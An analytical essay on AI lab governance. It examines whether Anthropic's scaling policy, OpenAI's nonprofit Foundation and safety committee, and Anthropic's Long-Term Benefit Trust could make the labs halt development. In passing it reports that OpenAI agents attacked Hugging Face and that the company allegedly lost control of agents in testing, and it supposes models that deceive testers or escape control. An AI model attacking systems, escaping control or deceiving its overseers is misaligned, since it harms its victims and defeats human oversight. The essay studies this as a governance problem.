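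Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed as a warning to the rest of the world. It is a weaker reason for dropping a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, because the company could apply the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure, as it did with ASL-3 in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. This is harder at higher levels, where caution might mean halting the company's main work because of a doubtful test. Williams and Freund report a related justification, that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold because doing so could force a pause. Any promise to stop creates this incentive when the lab judges itself. Anthropic removed the incentive by removing most of the consequences of admitting that it had crossed a threshold, but it could instead have let someone else decide whether it had.

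The third reason was that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable states, a standard called SL5, was "currently not possible". This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because Anthropic itself recommends security roughly at SL4, one step lower, for its most dangerous category of models. And a promise to pause until safeguards are ready is meant for cases where they can't be made ready in time.

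### Did the cost of the promise decide it?

Critics, some of whom had relied on the pledge, charge that Anthropic gave it up when keeping it began to require sacrifices. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy and wrote the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the comments on that post, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The critic added that Karnofsky had been an exception and had always been clear about the policy's limits. Another commenter disagreed about Karnofsky, citing his earlier report on "if-then commitments".

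The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached its next threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But Anthropic wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a higher one. It described the policy rewrite as a way to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

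Crossing the abolished threshold, however, would not have forced an immediate pause. Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and it had just published such a report for Opus 4.6. Later, a finding like the one Anthropic made in November would have triggered a more demanding requirement under version 2.2: security against theft by states. Unless Anthropic already had that security, it would have had to pause or invoke its exception within nine months of the rewrite.

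So the burden of keeping the promise did matter, and Anthropic hardly denies it. The company kept the promise while the safeguards were manageable and withdrew it when it concluded that later ones might not be. Anthropic maintains that much of the harm from a pause would have fallen on the world, which would have lost a careful developer at the frontier. Critics suspect that the company was protecting itself. A pause would have harmed Anthropic's business whether or not it also harmed the world, so the decision to avoid one doesn't show which motive prevailed. Anthropic revised its promise before the trigger occurred, and because of time inconsistency, even a sincere company could be expected to do that.

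Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave a promise in place that one will not follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the public cannot use. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

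They were less troubled than other critics partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If they were right, the pledge had little credibility, and withdrawing it gave governments and employees a more accurate picture of what Anthropic would do. This is a better defense of withdrawing the pledge than of letting people believe, for the preceding two and a half years, that it was firmer than it was.

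The three options also leave out a fourth: Anthropic could have kept the pause as its default and required the board and the Trust to approve any use of the exception. It already requires their approval when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The fourth option would still have required Anthropic to justify going ahead, while allowing it to avoid a pointless lone pause.

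Anthropic has continued to accept some delays. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in October that it had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In November the company postponed its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). These decisions suggest that Anthropic will sometimes give something up for safety. But its managers decided when to delay and for how long, and a promise to pause would have taken that discretion away from them.

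### "We would stop"

Outside the RSP, Anthropic has also described broader conditions for stopping. "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023, considered a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can control AI systems much more capable than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent such systems. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, Anthropic might help direct a collective effort toward safety research while AI progress halted.

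Both passages are mainly about what the world should do. Anthropic implied that it would stop too, but did not promise to stop first or alone. It did accept a demanding burden of proof, saying it would always act as though the world might be in the pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not." It also warned that such a scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so good results from weaker models would not rule it out.

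More recently, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, adding in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under this formula, Anthropic would have to be persuaded of the pessimistic scenario before it stopped, whereas in 2023 it needed evidence to set that scenario aside.

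Anthropic would be very hard to persuade, because Amodei's condition is that safe AI is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that the company's next model is too dangerous. If a model deceived its developers or escaped their control, they could blame the training method and try another. Even after a long series of such failures, the next method might still work. Amodei's view that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices encourages this response, because it makes each failure look like a correctable mistake. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. An argument would have helped outsiders, because they could then look for evidence against its premises.

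Anthropic could base a better trigger for stopping on its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The report divided the case that Anthropic's models were not dangerously misaligned into separate claims, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic could announce which of these claims would lead it to stop if they failed and were not repaired within a set time. Under the current policy, a failed claim would not automatically lead to a stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would weigh it along with other considerations.

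The argument against pausing alone would also apply if Anthropic decided that safe AI was impossible and its competitors disagreed. Stopping would leave the frontier to them, which is the outcome Anthropic cited when it withdrew its promise to pause. The case for staying would be weaker than before, because safety research at the frontier is worth much less if the problem has no solution. But Anthropic could still argue that it needed to stay to gather evidence and warn governments, the role it described for itself in its 2023 essay.

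Amodei does not explain who "we" refers to. The belief that counts could be his own, the board's or that of Anthropic's researchers, who may disagree with one another. He names no procedure, so the decision would presumably begin with him, and outsiders would learn that his belief had changed only if he told them.

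## Could OpenAI's board or nonprofit parent make it stop?

OpenAI's board has already tried to use its legal power to overrule the company's managers. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days, they agreed to take him back.

### The dismissal that failed

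OpenAI's directors formally had almost complete authority. The nonprofit managed OpenAI's business, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Ebrahim points out in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that Microsoft had no board seat despite investing billions of dollars in the company.

Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to Altman and the colleagues who followed him. By 20 November investors were considering suing the board, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

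The directors could dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, so the departing staff could probably have continued much of their work there. If the directors had held out, they might have been left running a nearly empty company while its researchers built the same systems outside the nonprofit's control.

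The directors' public reason for dismissing Altman was his lack of candour, though safety concerns reportedly played some part. They were not using an exit condition, since they did not invoke the charter or announce that a model was too dangerous or that a rival was close to AGI. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board ordered OpenAI to stop. A board that could point to a documented danger might win over more of the staff than one that had dismissed a popular chief executive with little explanation. But a long halt would threaten the employees' shares and the work they came to do, while a change of chief executive leaves the business intact. The directors might do better next time if they only wanted to delay a release, but probably not if they wanted to halt development.

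Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman stayed, while the directors who had worried most about safety left, as did leading safety researchers. Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, gave the licensee permanent rights in 2022 and later spun off its ice cream business. In both cases, people with money or scarce skills got around directors with strong legal rights, though two companies are a small sample.

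### The structure since October 2025

The crisis prompted OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Investors increased the pressure in late 2024, when they provided $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business. That December, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pushed for a different plan, and OpenAI completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

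The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Its control comes mainly from a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. At the restructuring, the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held 27%. Ebrahim infers that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which is too pessimistic because that control doesn't depend mainly on the size of its stake.

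Other shareholders can also remove directors, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote, the October 2025 stakes gave shareholders other than the Foundation 74% of the votes, or 47% without Microsoft. Shareholders therefore needed Microsoft's support to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacement. New share issues can change these percentages.

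The Foundation's most direct way to make OpenAI stop is its Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors who oversee safety across OpenAI. The committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model has not crossed any risk threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance the two. A shareholder who sued because OpenAI had held back a dangerous model would probably have a weak case.

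### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI accepted these terms so that the attorneys general would not object to the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, sets out similar conditions.

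California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee or a member of the public probably could not sue under it. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle also use their power to enforce the Foundation's charitable purpose against a safety committee that let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

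The California agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot drop it as easily as a statement of principles on its website. But voters may replace the people who negotiated the terms, and an attorney general could agree to relax them, a weakness Schelling identified in any commitment whose enforcer can be persuaded. Fried told Gioino that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

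Some changes do not need the attorney general's consent. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission or the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general could use that time to object or go to court. A material change to the safety committee's authority also requires advance notice, but with no minimum period. The Foundation's board may decide for itself whether to give up its special shares.

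The agreements also cover the charter in which OpenAI promised to stop competing. OpenAI told Delaware that the new company would use the charter's principles to carry out its mission, and it agreed with California to publish them. Not For Private Gain regards this as renewing the promise, but notes that OpenAI would have had to put the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation to make it legally binding. The agreements may explain why OpenAI left the charter online after Altman published principles that omitted the promise. They also give the attorneys general a good reason to ask OpenAI how it would apply the promise.

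Delaware and California took other action against OpenAI in 2026, after agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Delaware has served an investigative subpoena, as Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. In November California sued both the Foundation and the company, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The state seeks an injunction and civil penalties under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but gave investigators little beyond public information. No court has yet tested these allegations. Still, the suit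 makes it harder to dismiss the attorneys general as passive, though they acted only after the harm.

### If the committee found a model too dangerous

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that would earn it billions of dollars, but its safety committee thinks the model is too dangerous to release. Several groups would have to cooperate to stop the release.

| What has to happen | Who could prevent it |
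|---|---|
| Staff test the model and give the committee the results | Managers, by delaying or softening bad results |
| The committee votes to halt the release | Committee members who also sit on the company's board, if they outvote the others |
| The Foundation's board supports the committee | A majority of that board, by narrowing the committee's powers after notifying the attorneys general |
| The company holds the model back | Managers, until the Foundation enforces its rights or replaces the company's directors |
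| The halt lasts as long as the danger does | Staff who leave, investors who withhold money, or shareholders who remove directors |
| An attorney general sues if the directors give way for commercial reasons | An attorney general who prefers not to sue, or a court that disagrees |

The committee depends on the company for its evidence. Its chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives everything the company's directors receive, but this does not help if managers keep a worrying result from both boards. The Foundation can also demand access to the company's researchers and models, and if they disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. This is a strong right, but part-time directors have to know what to ask for. California alleges that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself learned of the attack only when the victim reported it days later.

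The committee can halt any release it considers unsafe, but no rule specifies a finding that would require it to do so. Its members could repeatedly approve doubtful models without breaking a rule, unless an attorney general could show that they had neglected their duty.

If the committee voted for a halt, the managers would have little legal basis for refusing. OpenAI had to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the Foundation and the company. The Foundation could go to court over a breach, or replace the company's directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive. But it would be reluctant to do so, because most of its own directors are also the company's directors.

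A delayed release seems achievable, because the researchers would still have work to do and the company could sell its existing models in the meantime. Halting development would be much harder. The agreements mention halting the "release of models or AI systems", but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released. The committee also oversees safety in development, so it might claim the power to stop a training run. But a September 2024 document apparently defines the committee's powers more fully, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain assessed the structure a year later.

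To make OpenAI give up developing AGI or assist a rival, the Foundation would probably have to appoint company directors willing to do it. Staff could then threaten to leave for a competitor, the same threat that defeated the board in 2023. The Foundation would also reduce the value of its own shares. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, that pays out only if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This is an especially poor incentive for a body that may have to order a pause, and Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias the committee toward speed.

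### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, tried to enforce its founding promises in court. He accused OpenAI, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-making business. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to Michigan Public (2026), or $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

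On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and pledged to appeal.

The verdict did not settle whether a lab's founding statements can create a duty that a court will enforce, which is the most important question for promises to stop. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had no charitable trust to enforce because he had given his money without conditions, but the jury did not have to decide whether that was right.

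Musk had three years to sue, but the two sides disagreed about when that period began. According to Daily Journal, he argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed to earlier events, including the creation of its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury concluded that Musk had known enough to sue more than three years before he did. If other courts treated gradual changes the same way, someone who waited until a lab had plainly abandoned its promise might be too late to sue, but suing at the first small change would mean having little harm to show.

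California's attorney general, the official best placed to help Musk, declined to join his lawsuit in April 2025, saying he did not see how it served the public interest, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Six months later, the attorney general made his own agreement with OpenAI.

### The same people on both boards

The attorneys general can fairly claim to have saved the nonprofit's control, since OpenAI's original plan would have ended it. Delaware's Kathy Jennings defends the result, saying it "requires primacy for safety and security". Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. Fried, who is mainly concerned about the risk to investors, considers it a flaw that the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. But that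 freedom would make it easier for them to stop OpenAI.

The Foundation strengthened its case in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Christiano listed "slowing development as necessary" among the steps developers could take alone. The Foundation presents the appointment as evidence that it wants people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. The appointment is good evidence that the committee will hear the case for stopping, but Christiano has only one vote there and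 none on the company's board.

Critics object that the Foundation's directors would mostly be overseeing themselves. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, found that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Christiano and committee chair Zico Kolter, do not also sit on the company's board. Two finance executives who joined in July 2026 sit on both. OpenAI has met the agreed minimum, and it must train the directors who sit on both boards every year to keep their duties separate. But the Foundation's main sanction is to dismiss the company's directors, and nine of the eleven people voting on that would be judging a board they serve on.

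Some directors also have money at stake outside OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* points to the company's $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo personally hold shares. A long halt could reduce what OpenAI needs from Cerebras, so both men could lose money.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. The 2023 board arguably tried to do so, although its defeat supports his wider point. Ebrahim adds that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission mentions it. Fried thinks the omission matters less, and he is probably right, because the agreements impose separate safety duties. The overlap between the boards is a more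 serious problem, which the Foundation could reduce by appointing more directors who serve only the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain also recommends full-time staff for the committee and written records of its decisions, which would let an attorney general check whether the members had considered only the mission.

### Labs under ordinary corporate control

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI have no nonprofit parent that could order them to stop. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they did not think a single corporation should control very powerful AI, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Alphabet, Google's parent company, still controls DeepMind, and its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta,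 and Musk controls SpaceXAI. Zuckerberg or Musk could probably stop his own lab more easily than the Foundation could stop OpenAI, but neither has a board that could force him to.

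## Could Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust make it stop?

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and dismiss most of its directors. The trustees cannot order a pause themselves, so if Anthropic's managers refused to stop, the trustees would have to act through the board. The founders, employees or other shareholders might take away the Trust's powers before a halt had lasted long.

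### How the Trust works

When Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023, it created a class of stock, Class T, that only the Trust holds. Class T stock lets the Trust elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. It has no economic rights, so the Trust gains nothing when the share price rises.

Anthropic phased in the Trust's power to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the schedule as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic reasoned that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that checks matter more as its effects on society grow. It promised the Trust a majority within four years. The board now has seven seats, and the Trust fills four.

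The Trust has seats for five trustees, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the original five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Because the terms are short, trustees can drop a colleague who performs badly, but a trustee who pushes for an unpopular halt also needs the others' support to stay on.

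The Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of particular beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and that aim includes balancing this benefit against stockholders' financial interests. A trustee who wanted a halt would therefore have to weigh its cost to investors. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) noted that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

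Besides choosing directors, the trustees can advise the company, and they receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's certificate of incorporation, lists among these the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The right to notice doesn't let the trustees veto an action, so they would presumably have to block it through the directors they choose, although a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the Trust as able to block important decisions. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy.

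Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust can reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. This is the closest thing it has to a direct veto, but managers could avoid it by making their case on other grounds.

### A majority that lasted about a month

The Trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, had joined them by early 2026. On 14 April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board.

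Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders: Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. As chief executive, Dario Amodei breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest, so he would have won a vote that split along these lines. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board.

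Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" board seats. An empty seat counts toward that majority but cannot vote. The Trust had left one of its seats empty for more than four months, even though it may one day need every vote it can get. The trustees could have restored their voting majority by appointing someone.

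### From a trustee's concern to a halt

Suppose a trustee hears that a model in training has deceived its testers, and Dario Amodei wants to continue training it. If the trustees could change his mind, he could stop the training the same day. Otherwise they would need to take the steps below. The times are rough estimates, since nobody has tried this.

| Step | Likely time | What could delay it |
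|---|---|---|
| The trustees obtain the evidence | One to three weeks | Disputes over access, or the need for an outside expert |
| They agree that Anthropic should stop, and advise the board | A few days | Disagreement among part-time trustees |
| The directors meet and vote for a halt | About a week | A tie, or Trust-appointed directors who disagree with the Trust |
| If the directors refuse, the Trust replaces them | One to five months | Finding people who are qualified and willing |
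| The board enforces the halt, if necessary by replacing managers | Days to weeks | Staff who leave or refuse to cooperate |

The whole process might take about a month if the directors were sympathetic, but three to six months seems more likely if the Trust had to replace them. Replacing them could still interrupt a long research programme, but it would be too slow to stop a release planned for next month. The trustees could shorten the process by agreeing in advance on a list of replacement directors.

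The directors are free to disagree with the trustees who appointed them, and may weigh profit against public purpose differently. The Trust's main sanction is to remove them, but doing so in the middle of a crisis would deprive the board of their knowledge of the company. Gioino reports that some decisions need a supermajority of the board. If a halt is one of them, the other directors could block it even if a majority supported it.

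The Trust is in a weaker position than OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which can appoint the whole board and has a safety committee with the right to stop a release. But Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the board they oversee, so they would find it easier to dismiss its members than OpenAI's nonprofit directors would, whose board overlaps with the company's.

### Could the trustees recognise the danger?

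By late October 2026 the Trust had four members and one vacancy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only one of the original five still serving. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

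Stubbs is well equipped to question a doubtful measurement. He also sits on JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he has recently written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI models that give different answers to the same question. Bernanke has had to act on incomplete evidence while markets panicked. Fontaine's experience would help with threats from states.

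None of the four trustees has made a career of AI safety research. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, has that background, but he left and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. That describes its members fairly, though a trustee can ask why the company ignored an alignment test without being able to design one. The lack of expertise matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, which is how Anthropic described its own results when it withdrew the promise to pause. Trustees who cannot assess such evidence themselves will tend to defer to the company's scientists who produced it.

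Morley and colleagues describe the trustees' broad right to request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Neither ground would normally cover the results of a safety test. But the trustees would have to know that the test existed, and this right does not oblige managers to volunteer bad news. The 2026 changes to the scaling policy gave the Trust more say over outside reviews of Risk Reports, which lets it draw on expertise it lacks.

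The trustees are only partly independent of the company. In January Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the Trust. In August he left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. Still, barring trustees from owning shares does little good if they can move straight into a senior post at the company. A waiting period of a year or two would easily close that gap.

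### What the Trust has done so far

The Trust's clearest achievement is its choice of directors. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI." There appears to be no publicly known case of the Trust delaying a release, changing its terms or making Anthropic rewrite its scaling policy.

The best opportunity came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The board had to consult the Trust before approving the change, but the trustees' advice does not seem to be public. They were in a weak position because the Trust did not gain its board majority until seven weeks later and apparently had only three members at the time.

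The Trust may have influence despite this silence. Advisers are often most effective in private, and managers may drop a plan because they expect the trustees to dislike it. But outsiders cannot see this influence, so they cannot rely on it. The Trust could publish a short statement whenever the company consults it on a change to the scaling policy, saying what it advised and whether the board followed that advice. This would reveal no technical secrets and would make the consultation harder for the company to ignore.

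### Who can overrule the trustees

The trustees and the stockholders can agree to change the Trust's powers. Under what Anthropic calls a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic designed the required majority to grow as the Trust's power phased in. It gave no figures in 2023, but reports in 2026 put the threshold at 85% of voting power. Gioino reports that such a majority could abolish the Trust and remove the directors it appointed.

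In early October, loops found no provision for an override in the certificate of incorporation, which allows Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent. The override mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might limit how the Trust chooses directors.

Anthropic disclosed much more about voting power when it filed its S-1 later that month. It set out five classes of stock:

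| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of general voting power in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on "certain limited matters" only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general voting power, through a single share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |
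| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

Four of the seven co-founders must agree on how to vote the Class F share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if they cannot, its votes follow the split among the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

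From these rules, one can work out who could reach 85%, if that threshold still applies and the founders' special share counts toward it. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that there are around 17 billion shares. The founders therefore hold at least roughly 10% of the Class A stock. That gives them about 5% of all votes on top of the 50.1%, and leaves everyone else with about 45%.

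| Who votes to override the Trust | Share of all votes | Result at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Every Class A holder except the founders | 45% | Fails |
| The founders and half of the other Class A votes | 78% | Fails |
| The founders and just over two-thirds of the other Class A votes | Just over 85% | Succeeds |
| The founders cannot agree, and 85% of Class A votes are in favour | 85% | Succeeds |

Investors could not override the Trust if the founders were united against them. The people who bought stock in the November share offering have little say, because the 1.127 billion shares sold were well under a tenth of the company (Anthropic, 2026). Even with the founders' support, an override would be difficult, because many small shareholders never vote and their shares would count against it.

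The founders may have an easier way to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting them do it together with the employees, which would mean no outside investor had to agree. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a month earlier that employees would get special stock to break ties on some corporate issues.

Employees could be a check on the founders, since many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also own shares and want their projects to succeed. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive against a board that had given them little explanation. Anthropic's trustees would probably need to show employees the evidence of danger before announcing a halt, or at least on the same day.

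If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is well protected against investors but poorly protected against the founders and their staff. For a promise to stop, protection against the founders matters more. They include the chief executive and Jared Kaplan, who as Responsible Scaling Officer decided with him whether a model had crossed a threshold. The Trust would be needed only if they did not want to pause, and it would then have to overcome their opposition.

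The Trust could have the most effect if the founders disagreed about whether to stop. It could then give those who wanted to stop a board majority, and their opponents might not be able to use the Class F share to override that majority. The Trust would also become much stronger if most of the founders left, though that may be many years away.

The enforcement rules raise a similar problem. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected their duty, so someone else must be able to. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement gives this power to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These parties are the most likely to sue over a halt that cost them money. The agreement gives no such right to employees or the public, who might want to sue if the trustees failed to act. Enforcement against inaction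 would be more credible if the agreement also gave the power to an outside body with an interest in safety, a role California's attorney general has in OpenAI's case.

### Failsafe or fatal weakness?

The designers justify the override by saying the Trust is an experiment. Anthropic wrote that such arrangements are rarely right on the first try, and that this one should be hard but not impossible to undo. Trustees choose their own successors, so without an override a misguided or captured Trust could keep control of the board indefinitely. The law professor Jesse Fried thinks the override makes the arrangement workable. He told Gioino it constrains the trustees "because they don't want to be thrown out", and he expects them to back off if investors strongly object.

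AI Lab Watch, a blog that scrutinises AI companies, regards the same effect as the central weakness. An early critique on the blog pointed out that stockholders need not use the override, because the threat of it could stop the trustees from acting against their wishes. It argued that nobody could judge the override without knowing how large a supermajority it requires, and suggested that Anthropic kept the details private because they would look bad. It also raised the concern that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might control enough shares to reach the threshold.

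If the override counts votes rather than shares, the worry about Amazon and Google now looks less serious, because much of the stock they own is non-voting. The argument about threats holds up better. Fried and AI Lab Watch both expect the trustees to push in a certain direction but stop before the company's owners revolt. Fried considers this an advantage because he wants the structure to last and investors to be safe from reckless trustees. But it is a serious defect in a promise to pause, because owners would be most likely to revolt against a long halt.

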